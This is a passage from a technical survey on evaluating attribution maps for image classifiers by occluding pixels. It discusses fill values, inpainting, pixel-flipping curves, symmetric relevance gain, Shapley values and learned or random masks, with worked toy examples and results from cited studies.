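As a check, Geiger and colleagues included a map with values only inside the area that experts had marked as diseased. It didn't consistently come out among the best. Either the classifier used information outside the marked area, or the replacements themselves caused the fall in confidence, and the experiment couldn't separate the two. They therefore stopped treating such tests as a measure of medically meaningful explanations. As a replacement, they prefer a generated healthy version of the same patient's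 scan, which they use with Integrated Gradients.

### Filling the hole with generated content

Agarwal and Nguyen generated backgrounds with DeepFill, a network trained to fill in missing parts of photographs. Like the conditional sampling of Zintgraf and colleagues, DeepFill uses the surrounding pixels, but it can produce textures and objects instead of just plausible colours.

A photograph of a freight car shows why filling the removed regions with generated content might help. A grey patch over part of the car lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391. When LIME greyed out regions of the background and left the car visible, the probability fell to 0.003. Anyone who used these numbers directly to measure importance would conclude that the background mattered more than the car. With generated content in the same regions, the drops were often smaller, and large only when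 the whole car disappeared.

Agarwal and Nguyen used generated fills in three methods, including the sliding patch, and report that the resulting maps were at least as accurate as before and less sensitive to settings. But DeepFill, which generated the fills, did poorly when only the object remained and the whole background had to be filled in. In pictures of birds, it added feathers and beaks to the background. Generated fills are therefore better suited to covering a small region than to covering most of the image.

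As with conditional sampling, predictable content gets a low value. If a patch covers the middle of a freight car, for example, the generator fills in the missing part of the car and the score barely changes. A generator that inserts a new object, such as a second bird, adds evidence that was not in the photograph.

Filling in the removed patches with DeepFill adds considerable computing time. Agarwal and Nguyen slid a 29-pixel-wide patch across the picture three pixels at a time, which makes 66 × 66 = 4,356 positions. DeepFill took 0.2 seconds per 512 × 512 picture on one graphics processor. At that speed, the filling alone would take about 15 minutes per photograph, though smaller pictures should be faster.

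### Changing the classifier or its output

Dropping tokens avoids having to choose a fill value and saves computation. But it requires a transformer and access to its internals, so it is no longer a black-box test. It also removes only whole tiles, so it can't remove a single pixel. When a patch covered part of a tile, Jain and colleagues dropped the entire tile. A gap in the token list isn't necessarily neutral either, because a network trained only on complete pictures has never processed one. The evidence that ViT-S copes well with such gaps comes from experiments.

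Balasubramanian and Feizi propose a similar method for convolutional networks, called layer masking. It applies the mask to both the picture and the grids of responses inside the network, so that the network processes only the visible part. They report much less missingness bias than from filling the removed area with grey or black.

Retraining instead makes covered pictures familiar to the network. In 2018, Hooker and colleagues proposed remove and retrain, or ROAR, which trains new copies of a model on pictures with pixels removed. Jain and colleagues adapted it by removing a random half of the tiles in each training picture. The retrained ResNet-50 kept its answers much longer as tiles disappeared, and its own LIME map now did better than the others. ViT-S behaved nearly the same before and after retraining. These results support their explanation that unfamiliar black tiles caused the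 original trouble.

Training ResNet-50 took around 20 hours on four graphics processors, but the main objection to retraining is that it produces a different network. If half of every training picture is missing, a dog's head will often be covered, so training strongly favours learning several independent signs of a dog. The original network may rely on the head alone. An importance map of the retrained network could then accurately show how that network recognises dogs but misrepresent how the original does.

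Sridhar and colleagues leave the classifier alone and correct its output. They multiply the logits z by a table of weights W and add a constant b for each class:

corrected logits = Wz + b

They choose W and b so that the model's corrected output for a covered picture matches its original output for the complete picture. For m classes, W and b contain m² + m numbers, about a million for ImageNet, so the correction suits tasks with few classes. By their measure, it often did better than retraining or a transformer adapted to ignore covered patches, although retraining did best on the brain scans.

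The goal of the correction is questionable for an occlusion test, because the corrected answer is supposed to be "tumour" even when the patch covers the tumour, which is when the score ought to fall. The correction also can't take the patch's position into account, because its only input is the logits. The constant b changes the score of every covered picture by the same amount, so if all the patches are the same size, it raises or lowers the whole map without changing which patch ranks highest.

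### Fill values in vision-language models

The fill still matters for newer models, but not in every task. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares replacing the entire picture with black, white or noise in Qwen3-VL-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters. The researchers copied the model's internal values at the text positions from a run on the original picture into a run on the replacement. On recognition tasks, the model then answered 81.9% correctly with noise and 91.7% with either black or white. On questions about locations and relations between objects, scores with the three fills differed by about a percentage point or less.

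Covering a region can also lead a model to report things that aren't there. In an example from *Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026), masking or blurring chickens near a fence led to descriptions of dogs or cows.

Covering much of the picture may also change nothing. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) divided pictures into an 8 × 8 grid and turned 25%, 50% and 75% of the cells grey in successive stages. Across 42,078 questions from 12 benchmarks, two Qwen models kept the same answer at every stage for 48.1% and 53.4% of the questions, and LLaVA-7B did so for 65.0%. Without any picture, the three models answered between 34.2% and 37.8% of the questions correctly. A stable answer therefore doesn't prove that grey is a harmless fill, because the model may be getting the answer from the wording of the question.

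Sending a black picture is a different test from sending no picture. *Seeing without Looking* uses a black picture for its "no image" condition because some models refuse a question without an image. But a model given a black picture still processes an image, and the fact that the picture is completely black is itself visual information.

### Covering an equal area somewhere else

An experimenter who can't find a neutral fill can measure how much damage it does. The method is to cover an area of the same size and shape at other places in the picture:

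1. Cover the region of interest and record the loss.
2. Cover equally large areas with the same outline and fill at, say, 99 random places that don't overlap the region.
3. Subtract the average loss at the random places from the loss in step 1.
4. Check how many of the random places caused a loss at least as large.

In the made-up dog picture, covering the head with a black square lowered the logit by 3. Suppose the same square lowers it by 0.4 on average at 99 other randomly chosen places, and never by more than 1. Subtracting that average gives the head a corrected value of 2.6, and the black alone is unlikely to explain the drop. If the average at the other places were 2.8, the drop of 3 would be almost no evidence that the head itself mattered.

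If the head were no different from any other place, it would cause the largest of the 100 losses only about once in 100 pictures. This calculation is valid only if the experimenter chose the head beforehand, because picking the highest point of a finished map and then comparing it with random places guarantees an impressive result.

A sliding-patch test already includes most of the control, because it covers equal squares all over the picture. The drops in score when it covers irrelevant areas show roughly how much effect the fill has alone. The control needs extra runs mainly for superpixels, traced objects and groups of patches.

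*Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) used two image generators and a simple blur to remove written text from photographs, then measured how much worse vision-language models became at reading it. As a control, it also altered areas without text in each picture, matching the text boxes in number, size and proportions.

| What they altered | Change in reading performance |
|---|---|
| Text, filled by the LaMa generator | −69.6 points |
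| Text, filled by the SDXL generator | −67.8 points |
| Text, blurred | −64.2 points |
| Equal areas without text | −0.1 points |

The three fills agree closely and the control shows almost no loss, so a general disturbance from the altered areas can't explain the result. The control isn't perfect, because text often has strong contrast and a generator may leave more visible traces over text than on a plain wall.

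The same difficulty affects black patches. A black square is conspicuous on snow and almost invisible on asphalt, so the control areas should have about the same brightness and contrast as the region of interest. They should also lie about as close to the centre of the image. Random areas may also contain evidence for the class. Blacking them out then lowers the score partly by removing that evidence, so subtracting their average loss makes the region of interest look less important than it is.

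A control is useless if the score has no room to fall. In a test of vision-language models, *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) cut off selected attention heads, components that pass information between parts of the input, from the image. It did this once with a photograph of the correct answer and once with a photograph that matched none of the four possible answers. The drop for the unrelated photograph was close to zero, probably because that photograph gave the model no visual evidence for the correct answer. Subtracting that drop changed almost nothing, so the paper also cut off other sets of heads with the correct photograph. These caused drops of at most 0.025, compared with 0.125 for the selected heads. The equivalent for pixel occlusion is to place the control patches in the same picture, where the class score starts equally high and the black has the same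 chance to lower it.

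## What does removing pixels one after another show?

In pixel flipping, covered pixels stay covered, unlike in an ordinary occlusion test. The experimenter covers the pixels that an importance map ranks highest, then the next highest, and so on until little of the picture is left, recording the class score after each step. Researchers mostly use the procedure to judge the map, because the score should fall early if the map ranks the pixels well. The experiment with the handwritten zero was a small version of this procedure.

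If removed pixels stay covered, each measurement also reflects the earlier removals. In the earlier model with nine redundant white pixels, removing any single pixel leaves the score unchanged, but if the pixels stay black, each removal from the fourth onwards lowers it by 1/6. Cumulative removal can therefore show that the score depends on pixels that seem irrelevant when removed singly. But the drop at the fourth step isn't specific to the pixel removed then, because any of the nine would have caused it if removed fourth.

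### From a ranking to a curve

1. Compute an importance map and rank the pixels or patches by their values.
2. Run the classifier on the untouched picture and record the class score.
3. Replace the highest-ranked pixels or patches with the fill value and leave them replaced.
4. Run the classifier again and record the score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the next in the ranking.
6. Plot the score against the share of the picture removed, and calculate the area under the curve.
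7. Do the same with a random order and, in many studies, with the ranking reversed.

We can compare areas by adding nine pixels that the classifier ignores to the nine-pixel model. The area under the curve is then 0.33 if the nine important pixels are removed first, 0.83 if the nine ignored pixels are removed first, and 0.66 on average if the order is random. A good ranking therefore gives a low area when the most important pixels are removed first and a high area when the least important are removed first. The random order is needed for comparison because a classifier that collapses after any small change gives a low area whatever the ranking. This model's single-pixel occlusion map is blank, so it can't rank the 18 pixels and on average does no better than a random order.

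The test needs one classifier run per step, so experimenters remove many pixels at once to keep the number of steps down. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which compares methods that trace a network's output back to the pixels, replaces 1,568 colour values per step with the average colour and records the logit. The whole curve for a 224 × 224-pixel picture therefore takes 96 steps. If a pixel's three colour values are replaced together, each step removes about 523 pixels, or 1% of the picture. The paper scores only the first 5% and the first 20% of the curve, which leaves out the late stages, when hardly any of the picture remains.

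### Pixels, blocks, deletion and insertion

The name "pixel-flipping" comes from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), who introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. LRP divides the output score among the units of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. To check the resulting maps, they flipped individual pixels in pictures of handwritten digits between dark and light, in order of relevance.

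Samek, Binder and colleagues (2017) adapted the test to photographs and called it region perturbation. They removed blocks of 9 × 9 pixels instead of single pixels and filled them with random colours. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) went back to ranking individual pixels for their deletion score, which is the area under the curve as the top-ranked pixels disappear. Because their method produces smooth maps, the pixels still tend to disappear in connected areas. They also introduced an insertion score, for which they start with a blurred picture and restore the top-ranked pixels first.

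With the same fill value, insertion uses exactly the same pictures as removing pixels from least to most important. Revealing the top 10% of the pixels on a grey background gives the same picture as greying out the lowest-ranked 90%. The areas under the two score curves are therefore equal, and a high insertion score means that the least important pixels can be removed without lowering the model's score much. Insertion is a separate experiment only when it uses a different fill, such as the blur used by Petsiuk and colleagues.

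Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, use both scores and start insertion from a grey image. Their method, SEAMS, searches for a small set of pixels that preserves a chosen output of the network. When that output was the class probability of a small vision transformer, the insertion area was 0.822 and the deletion area 0.257, a gap of 0.565.

### Scattered pixels and one solid block

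Two tests can remove the same number of pixels and still be very different. The figures below are for removing about 10% of a 224 × 224-pixel picture.

| | 5,041 pixels scattered at random | One block of 71 × 71 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Removed pixels with a visible direct neighbour | Over 99.9% | 5.6% |
| Length of the new edges, in pixel sides | About 18,000 | 284 |
| Tiles of 16 × 16 pixels affected, out of 196 | All | 25 to 36 |

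Removing scattered pixels takes away little content, because nearly every missing pixel has a visible neighbour of a similar colour. A person would see the scene as if through a wire mesh. But the dots create more than 60 times as much artificial edge as the block does, and they alter every tile that a typical vision transformer takes as input. The block hides everything behind it but leaves most of the picture intact.

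If removing scattered pixels lowers the score, the dot pattern could therefore well be the cause. If removing a block lowers it, the loss of content is a more likely cause, though the block can still introduce missingness bias. Schulz and colleagues' correlations rose when they removed tiles instead of scattered pixels, which also suggests that the two kinds of removal measure different things.

Whether the removed pixels form dots or solid holes depends partly on the experimenter and partly on the map. A grainy map, such as a plain gradient map, has its highest values scattered over the picture, so removing pixels in order of value produces dots, while a smooth map produces solid holes. If a study compares both kinds of map by removing single pixels, the grainy map may get credit for damage that the dots cause. The usual random order also removes scattered pixels, so it is a poor control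 for a smooth map. A better control would be the same map shifted to another part of the picture, which keeps the size and shape of the holes.

*Playing the Network Backward* scores each map by removing single pixels and by removing patches. For the patch test, it adds up the map's values in squares of 39 × 39 pixels and removes whole squares in order of their totals. On 565 photographs and a vision transformer, the gradient map and a method called attention rollout had nearly equal areas when single pixels were removed, at 8.08 and 8.06 (lower is better). When squares were removed, attention rollout did clearly better, with 5.25 against 6.03. Attention rollout tracks how a transformer passes information between its tiles, so it can locate a region but can't rank the pixels inside a tile. The gradient map may have done as well in the single-pixel test because it is grainy.

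Two other differences between the tests complicate this comparison. The areas for the pixel-by-pixel test cover only the first 20% of the curve, whereas those for squares cover all of it. Each square also contains 1,521 pixels, nearly three times as many as each step of the pixel-by-pixel test removes.

The order of the leading methods also changed. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, did best when pixels were removed one by one, and LRP-γ, a version that gives positive contributions more weight, did best when squares were removed. But with a different setting, AttnLRP scored about the same as LRP-γ on squares (4.44 against 4.45), so the change in order is only weak evidence that some methods do better on single pixels and others on squares.

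### Forty versions of one test

If the result depends on such choices, researchers who choose differently may disagree about which map is best. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) measured how often this happens. They combined five fills, four numbers of regions and two classifiers into 40 versions of the test and ran each on 100 ImageNet photographs.

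The removed regions were filled with the average colour of the dataset, a colour drawn from the picture itself, content from a random training picture, surrounding colours extended into the hole by a simple program (OpenCV inpainting), or realistic content generated by a diffusion model. Each picture was divided into 25, 100, 500 or 5,000 regions. In a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, these regions ranged from about 2,000 pixels down to about ten, so even the finest version removed small groups of pixels rather than single ones. Both classifiers used the same network design, ResNet-50, but were trained differently.

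In every version they ranked six kinds of importance map and a random order. When the most influential regions went first, the 40 versions produced 17 different rankings. When the least influential went first, they produced 23. An example with three of the methods shows how far the results can diverge:

| Fill | Regions removed first | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other training pictures | Most influential | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Gradient map |
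| Other training pictures | Least influential | LRP | Gradient map | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | Most influential | LRP | Gradient map | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | Least influential | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Gradient map |

Integrated Gradients ranks first in two rows and last in the other two, although its maps are the same in all four. Blücher and colleagues point out that someone could promote almost any method by choosing a suitable version of the test. The counts of 17 and 23 make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it is, since a swap between two nearly equal methods counts as a new ranking, but the table shows that the top places change too.

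### Why the two orders disagree

To explain the disagreement, Blücher and colleagues start by removing regions at random and tracking the probability of the originally predicted class. They call the average area under the curve the R-OMS score, short for "reference out-of-model-scope". A high score means that the classifier still recognises the original class when much of the picture is missing, which they interpret as a sign that the altered pictures are reliable test material.

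The fill influenced this score most, with a typical effect of 0.188 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the classifier and 0.037 for the shape of the regions. Fills from the diffusion model scored highest throughout. Pieces of other training pictures were natural on their own but scored low because they didn't match the rest of the picture.

Simple fills were more reliable with a few large regions, because many small holes produce the artificial patterns that cause missingness bias. The two inpainting fills were more reliable with many small regions, because a program can fill small gaps from their surroundings more easily than it can invent large missing parts of the same total area. A recommendation about patch size is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the fill.

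The classifier's training also affected the results. The ResNet-50 with the newer training confidently recognised the correct class even when a flat colour covered much of the image, while the one with the older training did not. Blücher and colleagues attribute this to the altered pictures in the newer training, from which the network learned to ignore uniform patches. The best fill may therefore differ between two networks of the same design.

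A high R-OMS score can also be an artefact of how the pixels were removed. A diffusion model that fills in the missing half of a dog keeps the class recognisable, and so does the outline of a dog-shaped hole. The score measures how much of the class the network can still recognise, but it doesn't distinguish what was left in the picture from what the fill put back.

The random area also limits how much a map's removal order can change the area. If the random area is 0.9, the score hardly falls under random removal, so removing the least influential regions first can raise the area by at most 0.1, while removing the most influential first can lower it by up to 0.9. If the random area is 0.2, these limits become 0.8 and 0.2. Tests that remove the most influential regions first therefore separate good maps from bad ones best when the fill is gentle, while tests that remove the least influential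 first do so best when the fill is harsh.

The measurements fit this explanation. As the random area increased, the differences between the methods' curves grew when the most influential regions were removed first (a correlation of 0.88) and shrank when the least influential were removed first (−0.92). With the harshest fills, the random order even beat established methods.

Blücher and colleagues then combine the two orders in a measure they call symmetric relevance gain:

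symmetric relevance gain = area with the least influential first − area with the most influential first

In the 18-pixel example, the score is 0.83 − 0.33 = 0.50. A random order scores 0 on average, and the theoretical maximum is always 1 because any room for improvement lost in one removal order is gained in the other. One formula in the paper reverses which area should be high and which should be low. In both the paper's diagram and this subtraction, a low area is good when the most influential pixels are removed first.

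With the combined measure, the 40 versions produced just 7 rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's result across the versions fell from 0.0110 and 0.0128 to 0.0005. Blücher and colleagues mention that Samek and colleagues had discussed a similar measure in an appendix, but that later work ignored it.

Checking that the versions agree removes a large source of arbitrary results. It takes little extra work, since a study that has already run one order only needs to run the other. Agreement doesn't prove that the shared ranking is right, because all the versions replace pixels and could share a fault.

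The final comparison used 25 regions and the program that extends the surrounding colours. Ordinary occlusion scored 0.33, close to LRP's 0.35 and above the plain gradient map's 0.25. Shapley values, which average a region's effect over many combinations, scored 0.47. Shapley values and ordinary occlusion have an advantage over maps that start from single pixels, because they are calculated by removing the same regions that the test removes. When the Shapley values were calculated with the average colour while the test kept its own fill, their score fell to 0.40. This was still higher than the other methods' scores, so the matching fill explains only part of their lead.

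### Holes that reveal what they hide

An accurate attribution map can do badly in this test. If the map traces a bird exactly, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the model can still recognize the bird from the outline. Its score for the class then stays high, which makes the map look worse than it is. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes this as class information leaking through the shape of the mask.

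ROAD (remove and debias) replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so the edge of the hole blends into the picture. Unlike ROAR, it doesn't require retraining the classifier.

Blücher and colleagues found that all three simple fills left the class more recognisable when the regions followed the outlines of objects than when they were squares, which is consistent with the leak. The two inpainting fills did worse with regions that followed outlines, because their content is harder to blend into irregular surroundings.

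Trędowicz and colleagues used ROAD as a second check. In their main test they removed the least important pixels first, filled them with the average colour and calculated the area up to 90% removal. For the ROAD check they kept only the top 10% of the pixels, filled in the rest with ROAD's method and recorded the probability of the class. These are some results for DeiT-III-B/16, a vision transformer. Higher is better in both columns.

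| Method | Area, average-colour fill | Class probability with 10% kept, ROAD fill |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 71.6 | 76.3% |
| iGOS++ | 65.3 | 45.1% |
| LeGrad | 63.4 | 27.3% |
| DAVE | 62.1 | 58.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 44.7 | 49.6% |

SEAMS does best in both tests, but the order of the other methods changes completely. LeGrad is almost 19 points better than Integrated Gradients in the first test and 22 points worse in the second. The fill can't explain all of this change, because the first column summarises a whole curve and the second describes a single point near its end. The ROAD fill may also favour scattered maps here. If the remaining 10% of pixels are spread over the whole picture, averaging between them restores a rough version of the scene, whereas a compact group of pixels leaves the rest blank.

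SEAMS also has an advantage in the second test, because it searches for pixels that preserve the output, which is what that test measures. Its search used different fills, so this advantage doesn't guarantee a good result. A more serious problem is that the tests disagree about SEAMS's own settings. Extending the search from 50 to 500 steps raised the area in the first test from 64.9 to 68.3 but lowered the ROAD result from 79.6% to 73.1%. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that a longer search marks fewer pixels, so fewer than the required 10% have a meaningful rank. Which setting counts as "more faithful" therefore depends on how many pixels the test keeps.

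### Repeating the test with a second fill

A simpler check keeps the maps and the order and changes only the fill. In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) did this for VMamba, a type of classifier that reads the picture as sequences of positions in four directions. Their method, also called MambaLIFT, distributes the difference between the logits of the picture and a reference picture. They removed 10% of the pixels per step in both orders and subtracted one area from the other, as in the symmetric relevance gain, but with logits instead of probabilities.

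On 1,000 photographs, MambaLIFT scored higher than an older method, MambaLRP, when the removed pixels were filled with the average colour. The scores were 4.16 and 3.88 on the smaller of two VMamba networks, and 3.81 and 3.72 on the larger. Both leads were statistically significant. When the fill was a blur instead, the lead on the larger network was no longer distinguishable from zero, and the 95% confidence interval for the lead on the smaller network dropped from 0.22–0.35 to 0.003–0.12.

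The tuning may have contributed to the difference. Kakati and Puhan chose the settings for both methods based on their results with the average colour on a separate set of photographs. They tried 15 combinations of settings for MambaLIFT and five for MambaLRP. Blur was therefore the fairer test, since neither method had been tuned for it.

Both methods were still far better than chance with the second fill. Random maps scored about 0.01, and their difference was positive for about half of the photographs. With the average-colour fill, the difference was positive for at least 99.7% of the photographs with either method. A removal test can thus clearly separate useful maps from useless ones without settling which of the useful ones is best.

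Matching the fill to the map's reference doesn't always help, either. On the smaller network, Integrated Gradients scored only 0.42 when its reference was the average colour that the test also used as its fill, compared with 2.54 when its reference was random noise.

### What a steep curve establishes

If removing pixels in the map's order lowers the score much faster than removing them in a suitable random order, the map identifies pixels that the score depends on more than others, at least when they are replaced together with this fill. After 20 steps of 1% each, the curve shows the joint effect of replacing 20% of the picture, not the effect of any single pixel.

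The test depends only on the order of the pixels, not on their values in the map. Importance values of 100, 2 and 1 produce the same curve as 3, 2 and 1, although the first set describes one dominant pixel and the second a gradual decline. Sensitivity-n, which compares the sum of the values with the measured loss, can detect this difference.

Kakati and Puhan and *Playing the Network Backward* also rank pixels by the size of their values, ignoring whether they are positive or negative. A pixel that counts strongly against the class is then removed early, which can raise the score. The map can therefore get a worse area even if its value for that pixel is correct.

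The score can start flat even when the map is good. In the photograph with two dogs, a map may mark both perfectly, yet the score can stay high until the removal has reached both. A steep fall doesn't prove that the removal order is the best possible, because another order might lower the score sooner, and there are far too many orders to try them all.

The map that best matches an object's outline may not produce the steepest curve. In *Playing the Network Backward*, the map that best matched the objects had 71% of its total value inside their outlines, compared with 64% for AttnLRP. But removing pixels in AttnLRP's order lowered the score faster. The area under the first 20% of the curve was 6.43 for AttnLRP and 7.48 for the other map. The classifier may use evidence outside the object, or AttnLRP's pixels may form a more disruptive pattern when they turn grey. Removing the same pixels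 with another fill, and then as whole blocks, would help distinguish these explanations.

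## Which measures count a pixel's effect in combination with others?

A pixel-flipping curve shows joint effects only for the order in which the experimenter removed the pixels. Averaging each pixel's effect over every possible order removes this dependence and gives the pixel's Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley introduced this value in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the players of a game. Here the players are pixels or patches, and the payoff is the class score.

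### The average over all orders

Start with a completely covered picture and reveal the pixels one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of pixel i is the average change in the score at the moment when i appears:

φ_i = sum over all sets A without i of [a! (n − 1 − a)! / n!] × [S(A and i visible) − S(only A visible)]

where n is the number of pixels and a is the number of pixels in A. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the pixels in A come before i.

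In the nine-pixel model, each of the first six pixels to appear raises the score by 1/6, and the last three add nothing. A given pixel is among the first six in two-thirds of the orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3 × 1/6 = 1/9. In the conjunction x₁x₂, the first pixel to appear adds nothing and the second adds 1. Each pixel comes second in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Single-pixel occlusion gave each pixel 0 in the nine-pixel model and 1 in the conjunction. The Shapley values add up to the full score of 1 in both models.

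Occlusion is the term of this average in which A contains every other pixel, so i appears last. This term has a weight of only 1/n. Occlusion gives the two extremes because a pixel that appears last adds nothing if it is redundant and everything if it is joint.

The Shapley value also divides each interaction effect equally among the pixels involved, as Deng and colleagues prove, instead of giving each of them the whole. For a pixel in the nine-pixel model, the division gives

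1/6 − (28/6)/7 + 8/8 − 3.5/9 = 1/9

In their "study room" example, the book gets 3 + 2/3 = 3.67 and the desk and lamp get 0.67 each. These add up to the full score of 5, whereas the occlusion values added up to 9.

An equal split is a convention, though, and it can misstate the effect of removing a single pixel. The Shapley values predict a loss of 0.11 when one of the nine pixels turns black, but the actual loss is 0.

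### Does independence make occlusion unbiased?

In their July 2026 taxonomy, Sarpong and Commey claim that occlusion is unbiased when features are independent. That claim already failed for the product x₁x₂, and it also fails for the redundancy model.

Suppose each of the nine pixels is white or black with equal probability, independently of the others, across a collection of pictures. For the picture in which all nine are white, occlusion with black still gives 0 and the Shapley value is still 1/9. Neither calculation uses the statistics of the collection, so independence can't make the two values equal.

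Arguably, the fill should come from the collection too. If each hidden pixel is white half the time, a completely hidden picture scores 0.73 on average. Dividing the remaining 0.27 equally among the nine pixels reduces the Shapley value of each to 0.03. Occlusion still gives each pixel 0, because eight white pixels are enough for the same score whatever the ninth one is.

Sarpong and Commey note that a hidden feature can take its values from the whole collection or only from pictures that match the visible part. The two choices give the same result when the features are independent.

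### Random masks

Exact Shapley values are out of reach for photographs. Even with 196 patches as the players there are about 10⁵⁹ sets to test, so researchers sample. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, use a simpler average over random combinations:

1. Draw a 7 × 7 grid and switch each cell on or off with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 × 256 pixels with smooth transitions between cells, and cut out a piece of 224 × 224 pixels at a random position. This is the mask, with values from 0 to 1.
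3. Multiply the picture by the mask, which dims some regions and leaves others visible, and record the class score.
4. Repeat with 4,000 masks for VGG16 or 8,000 for ResNet-50.
5. For each pixel, add up the scores, weighting each by the mask's value at that pixel, and divide by the number of masks times the average mask value.

The coarse grid avoids the fine patterns that switching pixels separately would create, which can disturb the classifier by themselves. It also reduces the number of possible masks, which would otherwise be too large to sample well.

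*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, apart from the smooth transitions between visible and hidden areas, a pixel's result is the average score of the runs in which it was visible. An irrelevant pixel therefore doesn't get zero. The toy models illustrate this if each pixel is switched on or off separately.

| Measure | Each of nine redundant pixels | Each of two joint pixels |
|---|---|---|
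| Single-pixel occlusion | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Random masks | 0.80 (ignored pixel: 0.73) | 0.50 (ignored pixel: 0.25) |

Random masks detect the redundant pixels that occlusion misses, but these pixels score only slightly higher than the background. Subtracting the average score over all masks would move the background to zero. With a limited number of masks, chance variation can hide such a small difference. Petsiuk and colleagues report noisy maps for some pictures, especially those with objects of different sizes.

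In one of their examples, ResNet-50 gave some probability to "cow" for a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" was highest on the only black sheep in the group. They suggest that the training pictures contained few black sheep.

### Learned masks

Random masks spend many runs on combinations that reveal little. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search directly for the smallest region whose removal makes the score collapse. They look for the mask that minimises

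λ × (amount of the picture removed) + S(picture after removal)

where λ sets how much a larger hole must lower the score to be worthwhile. Their standard version works as follows.

1. Set up a 28 × 28 grid with values from 0 (removed) to 1 (kept), starting with a hole in the shape of a central circle.
2. Enlarge and smooth the grid, shift it by a few pixels at random, and blur the picture where the grid has low values.
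3. Compute the class probability and its slope with respect to every value in the grid.
4. Adjust all the values slightly to lower the probability, the amount removed and the roughness of the mask.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds.

All the values change together, so the search can reveal that two regions matter jointly. But step 3 requires gradients, so the experimenter needs access to the network itself, not only its outputs.

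An optimiser can also use weaknesses in the classifier to change its answer without hiding the object. Without enough smoothing, one search produced swirls along the rim of a cup. Another drew sharp marks in the sky and left the pole it should have removed. The smoothing and random shifts in step 2 make these solutions harder to find but can't rule them out.

Fong and Vedaldi checked some results by covering parts of the picture with simple boxes. In a picture of a truck, a box based on the learned mask sharply lowered the probability of "truck", while a box over the rear bumper raised it from 0.717 to 0.850. In a picture of a plate of chocolate sauce, hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar of sauce. They looked through some of the ImageNet pictures of this class, and spoons seemed more common than jars.

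### Searching for a region that is enough

The search can instead look for the smallest region that preserves the answer when everything else is hidden. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) call such a region a sufficient input subset and find it by backward selection, which needs no gradients. The program hides pixels one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal lowers the score least, until all of them are hidden. It then restores them in reverse order until the score is high enough for the original decision.

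The program remeasures every remaining pixel at each step, so a picture with n pixels needs n(n + 1)/2 runs. A 32 × 32 picture needs 524,800, and a 224 × 224 one needs about 1.26 billion. For their later experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) also describe a version that uses gradients and handles pixels in batches (*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*).

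SEAMS, the 2026 method of Trędowicz and colleagues, replaces this step-by-step search with a learned mask. It fills hidden areas with a mixture of a strongly blurred copy of the picture and a copy with distorted shapes and colours. It then adjusts the mask to keep the model's output close to the original output, while penalising larger visible areas. It also rotates, crops and recolours the mixed picture at random, so that the visible region has to preserve the output under more than one exact arrangement of pixels.

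A small vision transformer kept an average class probability of 0.93 on ten pictures when at most 1.7% of each was left unaltered and the rest was blurred. The blurred part may have contributed to this result, since classifiers can often recognise blurred objects.

An image can have more than one sufficient region. In a picture of a basket of strawberries, SEAMS typically keeps one or a few strawberries and hides the others. Masks for a vision transformer and for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, shared only 13% of their combined area, while masks from repeated searches on the same network shared about 60%. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the two networks rely on different evidence. But repeated searches all start from the same uniform mask, so their agreement doesn't show that each network has only one sufficient region.

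Hiding part of a picture can raise its score for a class. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) has the experimenter fix the size of the visible region in advance instead of penalizing its area. In one example, showing only about 15% of the picture gave a higher score than showing all of it, presumably because the hidden part contained evidence against the class.

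### Needed and enough

*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) defines two separate goals: finding the smallest region one must delete to change the output, and finding the smallest region one must retain to preserve it. A region is needed if hiding it changes the answer, and enough if the answer stays the same when only that region is visible. Many pictures contain a region that is both, such as a single dog on a lawn, but a region can also be needed without being enough, or enough without being needed.

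If a photograph shows two dogs and either is sufficient for the answer "dog", neither is necessary, because hiding one leaves the other. The smallest region that preserves the answer when everything else is hidden contains one dog, while the smallest region whose removal changes the answer must include both. The reverse is true for a classifier that answers "rider" only if it detects both a person and a horse. Each is necessary but not sufficient, so the smallest region to keep contains both, and the smallest region to remove is either the person or the horse.

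The same happens with the nine redundant pixels if the answer requires a score of at least 0.5. Any three of them are enough, but seven must turn black before the answer changes. A map that marks three pixels and a map that marks seven can therefore both describe this model correctly.

### Adding patches one at a time

Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024), in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, build both kinds of region from patches with a method called MoXI. Its revealing version starts with an empty picture and adds the patch that gives the highest score. It then keeps adding the patch that scores highest together with those already revealed, until the classifier gives the correct answer. The hiding version starts with the complete picture and repeatedly removes the patch whose loss lowers the score most, until the answer is wrong.

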